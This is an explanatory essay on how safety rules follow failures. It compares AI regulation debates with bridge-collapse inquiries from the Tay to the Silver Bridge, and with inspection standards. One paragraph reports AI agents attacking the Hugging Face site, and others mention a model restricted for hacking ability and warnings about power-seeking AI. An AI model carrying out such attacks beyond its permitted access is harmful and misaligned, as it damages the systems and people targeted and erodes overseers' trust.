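# Safety rules written after failure: bridges, bank risk models and weapons, and what they suggest for AI

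## The claim that safety rules follow disasters

Most dangerous technologies come with safety rules. Engineers follow written codes when they design bridges, supervisors check the models that banks use to estimate their losses, and treaties forbid armies to use certain weapons. Many of these rules are much newer than the technology they govern, and many date from soon after people died or lost a lot of money. This timing is the basis for the general claim that societies write safety rules after disasters, not before them.

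People now make this claim about artificial intelligence (AI). An editorial from *The Economist*, republished by Mint in mid-2026, opens with it and gives three American examples: the Federal Reserve, which followed the Panic of 1907; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which dates from the Great Depression. It adds that AI has not yet caused a calamity, but might. In October 2026 an L.A. Times columnist went further in *Of course the government should regulate AI*, writing that regulation of technology "almost always comes well after" the public has begun to suffer the harm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the same point in passing about the oversight of industries such as cars, aircraft and food. An earlier paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), repeats the saying that aviation regulations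 "are written in blood" and concludes that AI rules ought to be an exception.

Not all of the usual examples involve a disaster, though. People knew of black lung, the coal miners' disease, by the mid-nineteenth century, but according to the L.A. Times columnist, federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. The harm built up gradually over that time rather than in a single event. *The Economist* itself attributes the FDA's creation to pressure from muckraking journalists. Pike, a blogger who wants AI rules before an accident, traces the American car-safety agency to a book, Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). These examples better support the claim that rules follow harm than the claim that they follow disasters. People who watch only for a major AI accident could miss harm that builds up slowly.

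The AI discussed here is mostly frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time (Brundage and colleagues include systems up to a year behind the best). Much of the worry in 2026 is about AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket on an airline's website instead of just suggesting a flight, as a chatbot might.

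Some people have turned the claim about the past into a forecast. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has more than once repeated a remark by the head of an AI company, whom he does not name. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell says the executive thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 Soviet reactor accident, because it would get governments to regulate. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* gives a fuller version, heard from Russell, in which the executive expects no government action before such a disaster and thinks the alternative is something bigger and irreversible. Gilman concludes that the industry's leadership has accepted that it needs a catastrophe, but one anonymous, secondhand remark is weak evidence for that.

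Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern neural networks, has made a similar prediction under his own name. He expects a "Chernobyl" late in 2026 or in 2027, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. He has in mind an AI-powered attack on energy systems, not necessarily a nuclear accident, that knocks out power or finance for a long time. The world could recover from it, and it might make political leaders pay attention.

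### What a safety regime consists of

A safety regime is the set of rules, inspectors, professional duties and penalties that control a technology's risks. Under the regime for family cars, a manufacturer may not sell a car unless its brakes and seat belts meet a standard. In many countries a garage tests the car again every year or two, and the mechanic who signs the certificate is responsible for it. The driver needs a licence, and police and courts punish people who speed. After a serious crash, investigators try to work out the cause, and their findings sometimes lead to a change in the standard.

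A rule may do very little without the rest of the regime. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law-review note that compares an AI bill with much older laws, describes the US steamboat law of 1838, which required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe but never defined "safe". Congress did not put rule-making, inspection, licensing and accident investigation under one agency until 1871. Two people who agree on these facts can therefore differ by thirty-three years on how fast the government reacted, depending on whether they are looking for a rule or a regime.

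### Reacting, anticipating and being warned

Reactive rule-making means writing or tightening a rule after harm has shown the need for it, while anticipatory rule-making means writing one before the harm has occurred, or before it has occurred on a large scale.

A rule written in reaction to a disaster can still prevent harm once it is in force. Aviation is the obvious example, which may be why people cite it on both sides. If the saying that safety rules are written in blood is right, aviation's rules came out of crashes. Yet in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell holds up aircraft as the model for acting first, since nobody may sell an aeroplane and put passengers in it until it meets the safety requirements. He wants a similar barrier before AI releases. His proposal is anticipatory because the barrier would go up before the AI equivalent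 of the crashes, not simply because it requires a test before sale.

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely known event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Political scientists coined the term and have studied how often such events change policy. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A company may learn a great deal from its own near miss, but the near miss cannot be a focusing event if nobody outside the company has heard of it.

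In the AI debate, a warning shot is a limited failure that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith wanted warning shots to come early, other things equal, because early ones are easier to control and leave more time for a response. He was not confident that they would be enough, because attention to a problem does not guarantee a solution. He also saw reasons to expect fewer warning shots as AI systems become more capable, whether or not the systems are safer.

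*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The paper models the race to build human-level AI as a game in which a disaster costs the leader and the follower the same amount, so that cost does not affect a developer's choice between leading and following. Even if a warning shot convinces every developer that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, their choices do not change. This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal cost, which real companies might not share. The paper allows an exception when a warning shot is severe enough to lead to a rule that imposes liability from outside the race.

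In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports that Hinton compares the attack to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and takes it as an alarm signal. It was not a near miss in the strict sense, since the attack really happened. It was a warning shot only if a larger danger lies behind it and there is still time to act, and people disagree about whether that danger exists. Calling the attack a warning shot is therefore partly a prediction, and doing so with confidence means claiming to know what comes next.

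### Three claims that people run together

Someone who argues that safety rules follow disasters may mean any of these:

1. Rules did come after failures.
2. Rules could not have come sooner.
3. Waiting for failure is acceptable.

Anyone can check from the dates whether a rule came after a failure, but the result depends on which cases are chosen. A list of famous disasters, each with the law that followed it, will make reactive rule-making look more universal than it is, because nobody remembers the collapses that codes prevented. A fair test also has to include rules that were written before a failure.

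It is much harder to establish whether rules could have come sooner, because they didn't. "Could not" is also ambiguous. It may mean that nobody understood the danger, or that people understood it but could not get anyone to act. Black lung belongs with the failures to act, since a century passed between recognition and oversight. So does the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, if Pike's summary of the official inquiry is right that NASA had ignored its own engineers' warnings. Russell's unnamed executive makes the same kind of claim about AI. He believes the danger is real but doubts that governments will act.

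Neely (2026) argues in *AI regulation* that when officials write rules before anyone agrees on how a technology fails, they tend to lock in the wrong fix, which is then very hard to remove. His short post gives only one example, encryption. California's Senate Bill 1047, an anticipatory AI bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, is a better one. It would have applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and also cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* explains that computing keeps getting cheaper. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of a training run of that size would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the bill would have stopped covering the models it was written for. Better algorithms might also have let developers reach dangerous capabilities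 with too few operations for the bill to apply.

The drafting history makes this weaker support for Neely than it first appears. An early version of the bill also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the operations threshold, so the drafters had foreseen the gap in that threshold. Political pressure had removed the clause by the summer of 2024. At least part of what looks like ignorance in the final text was a failure to act on a known gap.

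Whether waiting for failure is acceptable is a moral question that history cannot settle. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, comes closest to saying yes. In an interview with *Politico* that the L.A. Times columnist quotes, he argued for lighter regulation because the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Accepting some harm is not quite the same as waiting for a disaster. Every safety regime tolerates some harm, and cars kill people every day under rules that most voters accept. Altman's remark leaves open how bad the harm may get and who decides.

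Hinton answers with the example of thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he argues that the drug showed what is wrong with releasing a product first and suing the maker later. He wants AI companies to prove to an independent authority, similar to the FDA, that a model does more good than harm before they release it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects for a different reason. As the L.A. Times columnist describes his position, delaying AI regulation might leave it too late to work. The case for waiting depends on being able to recover from the first serious failure. People would live through the blackout Hinton imagines and learn from it, but later rules would not help if nobody could reverse the damage.

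Waiting for a disaster can also harm the technology, since legislators may write worse rules when they are frightened. Pike points out that after Three Mile Island no American nuclear plant got permission to start construction until 2012, and he fears a similar freeze for AI. The accident was not the only reason for the gap, because reactors were expensive and became more so, but his argument should appeal even to people who care mainly about AI's benefits.

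None of the three claims implies the others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* uses the fact that aviation rules came after deaths as a reason to write AI rules early. Neely thinks early rules go wrong, but he still wants regulators to enforce existing laws on computer misuse, negligence and disclosure.

### Four questions for each case

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, calls for historical case studies of events like warning shots and of what leads to effective change afterwards. Cases as different as a bridge, a bank's risk model and a poison gas can only be compared by asking the same questions about each. Four questions cover most of what is in dispute.

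1. **What did people know beforehand?** The best evidence is a document that someone wrote before the failure: a warning, a test result, a report of a near miss. One worried engineer's memo is weaker evidence than a profession's settled view, and hindsight makes every memo look prophetic. The answer bears directly on whether the rule could have come sooner.

2. **What failed?** It may have been a steel part, a calculation, an inspection or the rule itself. If the builders followed the code and the structure fell anyway, the code was wrong. If they broke it, a stricter code may be the wrong remedy. American steamboat accidents eventually came more from illegal conduct than from weak law, and Congress turned from writing rules to enforcing them. Where a rule came before any failure, the thing to look for is the harm that its drafters feared, and whether it would have arrived without the rule.

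3. **Which rule followed, and how long did it take?** The count should run from the failure to a rule that people had to obey, with the weaker steps in between on record. It also matters whether the rule addressed the thing that failed. A law that passes a year after a collapse may have sat in a drawer for a decade, in which case the collapse supplied the votes and somebody else had long since supplied the idea.

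4. **Did the rule last?** Legislatures repeal rules, companies find ways round them, and inspectors lose their budgets once the disaster is out of the news. Sometimes this happens very quickly. In mid-June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Fable, an Anthropic model, after tests had shown alarming hacking abilities in it. Russell mentioned the episode to Gilman as a hopeful sign that governments can act on a close call. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

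## Long-span bridges: the Tay, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows collapses

Famous bridge collapses are useful for studying these questions because official inquiries took evidence about what the designers had known. Engineers have kept rechecking the old calculations, and some disagree with the inquiries' conclusions.

A bridge designer has to estimate the greatest load the bridge will carry and the load that would break it. The factor of safety is the breaking load divided by the greatest expected load. A beam that would break at 40 tons and is expected to carry at most 10 has a factor of safety of 4. *Court of Inquiry Findings*, a history of the Tay Bridge inquiry, gives 4 as the norm in the 1870s. The same margin has to cover poor castings, rust, careless assembly and loads that nobody thought of, so bad castings alone can leave none for a storm.

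A design code is a written standard that fixes the loads, strengths and methods an engineer must use. Victorian railway engineers largely chose their own. On 24 May 1847 a railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester fell under a train, and five people died. The bridge had cast-iron beams joined end to end, with wrought-iron ties added as a precaution. Sean Brady, a forensic engineer, explains that the ties squeezed and bent the beams, which buckled sideways. The Board of Trade, the government department that supervised railways, had passed the bridge the year before. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer and historian at Duke University, recounts in American Scientist (2004) that its inspector disliked the design but approved it because so many similar bridges were apparently doing well.

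After the Dee collapse, a royal commission studied the use of iron in railway bridges. The collapse led to a lot of research on iron but no code, because in 1849 the commission advised against any law on the form or proportions of such bridges. It did not want to restrict engineers' inventiveness.

### The Tay Bridge, 1879

Thomas Bouch's bridge carried the North British Railway across two miles of the Firth of Tay to Dundee. It opened on 1 June 1878 and was then the longest bridge in the world. Near the middle, thirteen long spans called the high girders left 88 feet of clear height for ships. They stood on piers made of six cast-iron columns each, braced by horizontal struts and diagonal tie bars.

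Wind blowing across such a bridge pushes on the girders at the top of each pier and on any train inside them. This shifts the top of the pier sideways, which stretches the diagonal ties. It also starts to tip the pier, so the columns on the sheltered side press down harder and those on the windward side begin to lift. The same push lifts the windward columns more if the pier is taller or narrower.

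Suppose the wind acts on 1,000 square feet of ironwork and train. The sideways force is 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 British tons, at 10 pounds per square foot, and 56,000 pounds, or exactly 25 tons, at 56 pounds per square foot. If the force acts 88 feet above a base 20 feet wide (a round number, for illustration), the lift on the windward side is 88/20, or 4.4, times the sideways force. That is about 20 tons at the lower pressure and 110 tons at the higher one. The weight of the bridge and the bolts at the pier's base have to resist this lift.

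In October 1869 Bouch asked William Yolland, the Board of Trade's chief inspector of railways, whether he needed to allow for wind pressure on open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet. Yolland replied three days later that the Board did not take it into account. The project later ran late and over budget, and Bouch lengthened eleven of the high spans to 245 feet and two to 227 feet, which reduced the number of piers by one. Yolland's answer did not apply to these longer spans or to the piers, because Bouch had asked only about girders of up to 200 feet.

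In 1873 Bouch was also planning a suspension bridge across the Firth of Forth. The Astronomer Royal, George Airy, advised him that wind pressure might reach 40 pounds per square foot in places but would average about 10 over a span of 1,600 feet. Bouch used the lower figure for the Tay as well. *Wind Theory*, a modern technical account, notes that this was the lowest value anyone had recommended to him, when French and American engineers were using 40 to 50. William Rankine's standard British textbook gave 55 as the highest pressure seen in the country, but William Pole, an engineer who advised Bouch at the inquiry, did not believe that any bridge designer paid attention to it.

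There were also warnings before the collapse. General Hutchinson, the Board of Trade inspector, tested the bridge in February 1878 with six coupled locomotives of 73 tons each, running at 40 miles per hour. In a passage that Banerjee reprints, Hutchinson approved the bridge, suggested a limit of 25 miles per hour and added that he would like to watch a train cross in a high wind, but he did not make that a condition of opening. Trains often broke the speed limit. In October 1878 Henry Noble, a bricklayer who worked as Bouch's maintenance inspector, noticed that some tie bars were loose enough to rattle. He packed the joints with about 100 bits of iron without consulting Bouch.

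On the night of 28 December 1879 a gale blew almost straight across the Tay Bridge. All thirteen high girders fell into the river with a train inside them, and everyone on board died. The ticket collectors counted 74 or 75 people, though the list of known victims has 59 names.

The court of inquiry reported on 30 June 1880, according to The Courier. Its three members agreed that the cross-bracing and its fastenings had been too weak for the gale, but they wrote two reports. Henry Rothery, the chairman, held Bouch mainly responsible for bad design, construction and maintenance. Yolland and William Barlow, both engineers, thought that assigning blame was outside their remit. Yolland had also given advice on the bridge, and the legal writer Robert Shiels has argued that this made the inquiry procedurally unsound.

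The weakest parts were the lugs, small cast-iron ears on the columns that held the ends of the tie bars. The foundry had cast their bolt holes with a taper, so each bolt pressed on an edge instead of a flat surface. Rothery noted that in tests the lugs could bear only about a third of what their size suggested. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose Bouch had sized the bracing for 10 pounds per square foot with a factor of safety of 4. Sound bracing would have broken at 40. With lugs at a third of their strength it would have broken at about 13. (Bouch said he had made no special allowance for wind at all, so the real margin is uncertain.)

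The strength of the wind is still disputed. Benjamin Baker, an engineer who gave evidence for Bouch, argued that its pressure was no more than 15 pounds per square foot because the signal box windows had survived, according to The Open University. Henry Law, the court's engineering adviser, calculated that overturning a pier in one piece would take 32.7 pounds per square foot with a train on it and 36.4 without, The Open University reports. If Baker was right, the bracing must have given way well before the wind was strong enough to do that. Pole and his colleague Allan Stewart estimated that a wind pressure of 30 pounds per square foot would put a stress of about 10 tons per square inch on the ties, twice the usual limit. But The Open University's *Pole and Stewart report* explains that nobody could calculate such a framework reliably by hand, because too many bars shared the load, and Law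 did not attempt it.

Some modern engineers think repeated loading from passing trains wore out the lugs, a process called metal fatigue. Petroski agrees, citing old photographs that show many broken lugs. *The Tay Rail Bridge disaster revisited* (Martin and MacLeod, 2004) calls the evidence for fatigue weak. In its computer model of a pier, the windward column lifts at its base, which overloads the ties, and the pier topples. *Fatigue Theory* replies with testimony that the storm was not exceptional. The two explanations differ less than they seem to, because bracing this weak could fail without an exceptional storm.

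Yolland and Barlow pointed out that neither the Board of Trade nor the engineering profession had any rule on wind pressure. The Open University's *Conclusion of the BoT enquiry* quotes their recommendation that the Board have one drawn up. Rothery thought engineers should settle the rule among themselves. Hansard records that the Board had appointed a committee by July 1880 and expected its report soon after Whitsun 1881. Yolland and Barlow sat on the committee with the physicist George Stokes and two other engineers.

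The committee's difficulty was that observatories measured how many miles of wind passed in an hour, whereas bridges fall in gusts. At Bidston Observatory, near Liverpool, it could compare both kinds of record. It found that the highest pressure during a strong wind, in pounds per square foot, was roughly

P = V²/100

where V is the average speed over the hour in miles per hour. Glasgow recorded 71 miles per hour on the night of the disaster, which gives about 50 pounds. The committee settled on 56, equivalent to an hourly average of about 75 miles per hour. It wanted a factor of safety of 4 on top of that, or 2 where only the structure's own weight kept it from overturning. Bidston had recorded higher pressures, but the committee thought that the margin would cover them.

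From then on, about eighteen months after the collapse, British railway bridges had to allow for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot. The figure was a cautious guess. Stanton's *Experiments on Wind-Pressure* dates the start of the National Physical Laboratory's research to 1902, and Baker's own measurements at the Forth suggested that the older readings had been too high. Even so, the figure is close to modern British requirements, which *Wind Theory* puts at over 50. The rule did not cover lugs, foundry work or bricklaying, but such a high design pressure partly compensated for weaknesses in them. Bracing designed for 56 pounds with a safety factor of 4 would break at 224, and even with lugs at a third of their strength it would hold to about 75.

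### The Quebec Bridge, 1907

Bouch lost the Forth commission after the disaster. In place of his suspension bridge, John Fowler and Baker built an enormous cantilever bridge, partly to reassure the public. In a cantilever bridge, arms reach out over the water from each main pier, other arms anchored to the shore balance them, and a central span hangs in the gap. The Forth bridge was a success, and engineers elsewhere copied its design. The bridge planned for the St Lawrence near Quebec was to have a main span of 1,800 feet, almost 100 feet longer than the Forth's.

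The first plans for the Quebec Bridge had a span of 1,600 feet. In 1900 Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer in New York, lengthened it to 1,800 feet so that the piers could stand in shallower water, where they would be cheaper and quicker to build. For a given weight per foot, the bending in a span grows with the square of its length, so the change increased the bending by about 27 percent (1,800²/1,600² = 1.27). Stronger members are also heavier, which adds to the load. A designer therefore has to assume a weight, size the steel, calculate the resulting weight and repeat until the two weights match. Peter Szlapka, the Phoenix Bridge Company's design engineer, kept the old estimate of the bridge's own weight instead of repeating the calculation.

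In early 1906 an inspector told Cooper that the steel was much heavier than planned. The estimated weight rose from 62 million pounds to 73 million, an increase of 18 percent. By then the company had made much of the steel and put up part of it. Cooper calculated that the stresses would be 7 to 10 percent higher than intended and accepted them, although his specification already permitted unusually high stresses. Nobody could overrule him. When the Canadian government proposed an independent review of his decisions in 1903, he objected to being treated as a subordinate, and the government gave way.

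The heaviest compression in a cantilever is along the bottom edge of the arms, called the lower chord. A long member in compression can buckle, or bow sideways, well before the metal crushes. Each lower chord at Quebec consisted of four tall steel plates held in position by light diagonal lacing. If the lacing was too weak, the plates would bow separately.

In August 1907 the men on the site found that some of the chords were bending. One in the south anchor arm was out of line by three-quarters of an inch, and a week later by about two inches. The company's engineers argued that it must have been bent before it left the workshop. Cooper's inspector, Norman McLure, took the measurements to him in New York, and on 29 August Cooper telegraphed the company's office in Pennsylvania, telling it to put no more load on the bridge. Nobody passed this on to the site in time, and the bridge fell that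 afternoon, near the end of the shift. American Scientist reports that 86 workers were on the bridge and 11 survived, so 75 died.

In 1908 the royal commission traced the collapse to the lower chords and their lacing, and to errors of judgement by Cooper and Szlapka. It also found that the mistake over the weight would have condemned the bridge even if the chords had been strong. Petroski stresses that the project was badly organised, with Cooper supervising from a distance without visiting the works, and Szlapka visiting but having no field experience to help him recognise a warning.

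The commission also found that engineers did not yet know enough about how large steel columns behave to design a bridge like Quebec economically. The Tay was different, because a better wind allowance was already in print when Bouch chose his. Cooper could not have looked up the strength of the Quebec chords, though he could have paid for tests.

The first change was to the bridge itself, and the commission did not produce a code. The Canadian government took over the project, appointed a board of engineers and had large model columns tested to destruction. The second design was about two and a half times as heavy as the first. The new bridge's central span fell into the river during lifting in 1916, killing 13 more people, and trains first crossed in 1917. Several Canadian provinces began to license engineers in 1920. People often credit the Quebec disaster for this, but the link is hard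 to prove because more than ten years had passed.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940

After Quebec, designers of the longest spans preferred suspension bridges, in which the deck hangs from cables. A girder or truss along the deck stiffens it so that a heavy lorry does not make the road dip. The theory the designer uses determines how deep this girder or truss has to be.

The older elastic theory assumed that the cable keeps its shape when traffic crosses. Deflection theory, which Josef Melan published in 1888 and Leon Moisseiff applied to the Manhattan Bridge in New York, takes account of the fact that the cable sags a little further under the load. The bending that is left for the deck at any point is

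M = M₀ − hy − (H + h)v

Here M₀ is the bending that would occur if the deck carried the traffic alone, H is the horizontal pull in the cable from the bridge's own weight, h is the extra pull from the traffic, y is the depth of the cable below its supports, and v is the additional sag. Elastic theory leaves out the last term. In a long, heavy bridge, H is so large that even a small sag removes most of the bending. Designers could therefore make the deck much shallower and save a lot of steel. The George Washington Bridge opened in New York in 1931 without a stiffening truss, and its weight of 31,000 pounds per foot kept it steady.

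The equation is about loads that stay still or move slowly. It contains nothing about oscillation.

The Tacoma Narrows, in Washington State, needed only a two-lane road. The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, planned to stiffen the bridge with trusses 25 feet deep. Moisseiff proposed solid plate girders 8 feet deep, which were cheaper and looked more elegant. The main span was 2,800 feet long and 39 feet wide, a ratio of about 72 to 1. Brady notes that this was more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, which was also much heavier, and that the Tacoma deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot.

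The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge rippled in light winds from the day it opened, 1 July 1940, and drivers called it Galloping Gertie. Other new suspension bridges also moved. Their engineers tied them down with extra cables but disagreed about where the cables should go. At the University of Washington, Burt Farquharson tested models of the Tacoma bridge, and in the week before the collapse he suggested cutting holes in the girders or covering them with curved panels to let the wind past. On 7 November, in a wind of 42 miles per hour, a clamp on one cable slipped and the deck began to twist, with one edge rising while the other fell. The deck broke up about an hour later, but no people died.

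Many textbooks explain the collapse as simple resonance, as when someone pushes a swing in time. Wind does shed regular swirls of air, called vortices, from a blunt object. But at that speed they would have come off the deck about once a second, while the deck was twisting about once every five seconds. The timing was wrong. The better explanation is feedback. As the deck twisted, it changed the angle at which the wind met it, and this changed the wind's push in a way that drove the twist further. In a simplified form, if θ is the angle of twist,

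Iθ″ + (c − a)θ′ + kθ = 0

where I is the deck's resistance to being set turning, k is its stiffness against twisting and c is the friction that damps the motion. The term a is the wind's contribution, and it grows with wind speed. While a is smaller than c, a twist dies away. Once a exceeds c, the wind puts in more energy on each cycle than friction removes, and the smallest twist grows. Engineers call this torsional flutter. A narrow, light deck with shallow girders has little stiffness or friction to set against it.

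The Tay rule would not have prevented the Tacoma Narrows collapse. By the committee's formula, a 42-mile-per-hour wind exerts a pressure of about 18 pounds per square foot, less than a third of the 56 that the rule told designers to assume. A bridge could be strong enough to withstand three times that pressure, applied steadily, and still shake itself apart.

The Federal Works Agency appointed the engineers Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff to investigate the Tacoma Narrows collapse. They reported in March 1941 that Moisseiff had followed accepted practice and that the bridge was safe against steady loads. They blamed oscillations made possible by its extreme flexibility, and added that the profession had not realised that forces known to have wrecked small, light suspension bridges could affect one of this size. They called for research, including tests on models. Farquharson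 tested the design of the replacement in a wind tunnel, and the new bridge opened in 1950 with deep open trusses and a wider deck. Such tests became normal for long suspension bridges through professional practice, although no law required them at first.

Brady traces wind failures of suspension bridges back to 1818. In 1842 the Institution of Civil Engineers published observations of the wind's effects on the Menai suspension bridge. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied the earlier failures one by one and added stiff trusses and diagonal stay cables to prevent another. In 1894 the US Army's chief of engineers still listed oscillations among the subjects for a board on long suspension spans. But Roebling's bridges gave so little trouble that later designers thought his stays were unnecessary and left them out. Of the three collapses, Tacoma Narrows is the clearest case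 in which people had known enough to prevent the failure but stopped using that knowledge.

### A failure every thirty years

Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker's 1977 study of 143 structural accidents is best known for a pattern in the dates of a few bridge failures. To the Tay, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows collapses, they added the steel box-girder bridges that fell during construction in 1970, at Milford Haven in Wales and West Gate in Melbourne. A box girder is a hollow beam of thin steel plates, and Brady explains that the plates buckled because of slight bulges and stresses left by welding. A British committee under Alec Merrison issued interim design rules in 1971, a faster response than any after the Tay collapse.

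| Failure | Years since the one before | Type of bridge | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | | Cast-iron girder with ties | 5 |
| Tay, 1879 | 32 | Iron truss on tall piers | 59 known, perhaps 75 |
| Quebec, 1907 | 28 | Steel cantilever | 75 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 33 | Suspension | 0 |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | 30 | Steel box girder | 4 and 35 |

Sibly and Walker thought that these bridges had failed in the same way. Each type of bridge had a good record, and designers kept making it longer or lighter. An effect that had been too small to matter in the early examples then determined whether the bridge stood. By then the designers had forgotten what their method assumed. Thirty years might be about long enough for one generation of engineers to fail to pass those assumptions on to the next.

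Petroski built this into a general account of how engineers learn and forget. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) describes a cycle in which failure makes designers cautious, caution produces good bridges, and a run of good bridges makes designers bold again. Sibly's warning signs were increasing span and slenderness, growing confidence in the analysis and a shrinking factor of safety. Petroski's *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* (1995) adds that engineers learned least from past failures when bridge building was advancing fastest, between the 1840s and the 1930s.

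The gaps average 30.75 years and range only from 28 to 33. If the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, all four gaps would land in that range about once in 4,000 tries. But that calculation assumes that whoever picked the five cases ignored their dates. There are about 460 million ways to pick five accidents out of 143, and a great many of those sets will be evenly spaced.

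Sibly and Walker looked for established designs that failed through some new behaviour, but this criterion is loose. Petroski leaves out the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which fell in 2007, on the grounds that the plates joining its members were too small. The Tay's lugs and Quebec's lacing were also too weak, yet both bridges are on the list. The list also omits the suspension bridge at Great Yarmouth, whose collapse killed about 79 people in 1845. Sibly and Walker offered the timing as something to discuss, not as a serious finding.

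The generational explanation fits Tacoma best, since Moisseiff was born three years after Roebling died. It fits Quebec poorly, because Cooper was 68 and had been building bridges since the 1870s, and no earlier generation had known how chords of that size behave. The three bridges were also of different types, so it is unclear why the lessons of one collapse should have saved the next bridge. Petroski's cycle of confidence is more plausible because it does not need a fixed period, but the evidence for it comes mostly from bridges that fell. Nobody has counted the bridges with long spans, slender decks and confident designers that are still standing.

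In 1993 Petroski suggested that the next major failure might come around 2000 and that cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from straight cables fixed to towers, were the type most likely to fail. None of them collapsed, but two footbridges swayed as people walked across them. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris swayed on its opening day in 1999, although 150 people had danced on it as a test, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000. Walkers push slightly from side to side, at half the rate of their footsteps. When the deck began to move, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, which made it move more.

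Petroski counted these footbridges as the failure that was due. They do fit his mechanism, because a sideways force that designers had always ignored turned out to be decisive. But they are a poor test of his prediction, since they were not the type of bridge he had predicted, nothing fell down, nobody died, and he decided only afterwards that they counted. Writing for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) in 2006, he also allowed that the real failure might simply be late. A forecast is very hard to get wrong if either a closed footbridge or a collapse some years later can satisfy it. He predicted the next failure for around 2030, again with cable-stayed bridges as the most likely type.

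In the same article he mentions engineers who would not want failures to stop altogether, because that would waste material on excessive caution. This is reasonable for a swaying footbridge that reopened in February 2002 with dampers fitted, but much harder to accept for Quebec, where 75 people died and a few tests on columns could have supplied the same knowledge.

Cable-stayed bridges may be better evidence that engineers can learn without a collapse. In the 1990s their cables vibrated, often in combined wind and rain, and those on China's Dongting Lake Bridge swung up to four feet. Engineers added ridges to the cables to break up trickles of water, tied cables together and installed dampers, which reduced the movement to acceptable levels. Petroski worries that these repairs made engineers confident while the aerodynamics remained partly unexplained. The repairs were still a response to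 near misses on bridges already in use, where inspectors have a chance to notice problems before a collapse.

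## Bridge inspection: from the Silver Bridge to the Key Bridge

Design codes apply before a bridge opens. Afterwards steel rusts, rivers shift their beds and lorries get heavier, so the designer's calculations slowly go out of date. No federal law in the United States required bridge inspections until 1968, when Congress passed one after the Silver Bridge fell into the Ohio River.

### The Silver Bridge, 1967

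The Silver Bridge opened in 1928 between Point Pleasant, West Virginia, and the Ohio shore. It was a suspension bridge hung from chains of eyebars instead of wire cables. An eyebar is a long flat steel bar with a hole, or eye, at each end. A pin through the eyes joins one link to the next, as in a bicycle chain. Each link had only two bars, side by side. The towers rocked on their bases as the chains moved, and the chains held the towers upright.

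At about 5 p.m. on 15 December 1967, in rush-hour traffic, one bar on the Ohio side broke at a crack about an eighth of an inch deep in the lower edge of its eye. The upper edge then had to carry the bar's whole load, and it tore. The second bar in the link now pulled on only one end of the pin, which twisted the joint until the bar slipped off. With the chain parted, nothing held the towers up, and the entire bridge fell within about a minute, killing 46 people. The two-bar link had no redundancy, whereas a wire cable can lose a few of its thousands of wires and still hold.

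The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that had started work only that April, traced the crack to corrosion in steel under constant high stress. When engineers designed the bridge in 1927, they did not know that this kind of steel could crack that way in ordinary country air. The crack had started on the inner surface of the eye, where the pin and neighbouring parts hid it. The board concluded that inspectors could not have found it with any method of the time unless they took the joint apart.

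President Lyndon Johnson signed the Federal-Aid Highway Act on 23 August 1968, about eight months after the Silver Bridge collapse. The act required the Secretary of Transportation to set standards for inspecting bridges. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) published the National Bridge Inspection Standards on 27 April 1971, more than three years after the collapse. The standards required states to inspect each bridge on federally aided highways at least every two years, use qualified inspectors and keep an inventory. In 1978 Congress extended the system to bridges on all public roads.

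The standards were a poor match for the failure. If they had been in force in 1967, an inspector could have examined the Silver Bridge joint on schedule and seen nothing wrong. The direct remedy was to stop relying on two-bar links, and West Virginia closed a sister bridge at St. Marys and demolished it in 1971. The standards instead addressed a wider problem, that the country had no national record of its bridges or their condition.

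### What later collapses added

The next three major cases all involved bridges that inspectors had visited regularly.

| Collapse | Deaths | What inspection had missed | Federal response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bridge, 15 December 1967 | 46 | No national inspection rule existed | Inspection standards, 27 April 1971 | 3 years 4 months |
| Mianus River, 28 June 1983 | 3 | A part whose failure alone drops the span | Special inspection of such parts, 1988 | 5 years |
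| Schoharie Creek, 5 April 1987 | 10 | The riverbed under the piers | Underwater inspection, 1988 | 1 year |
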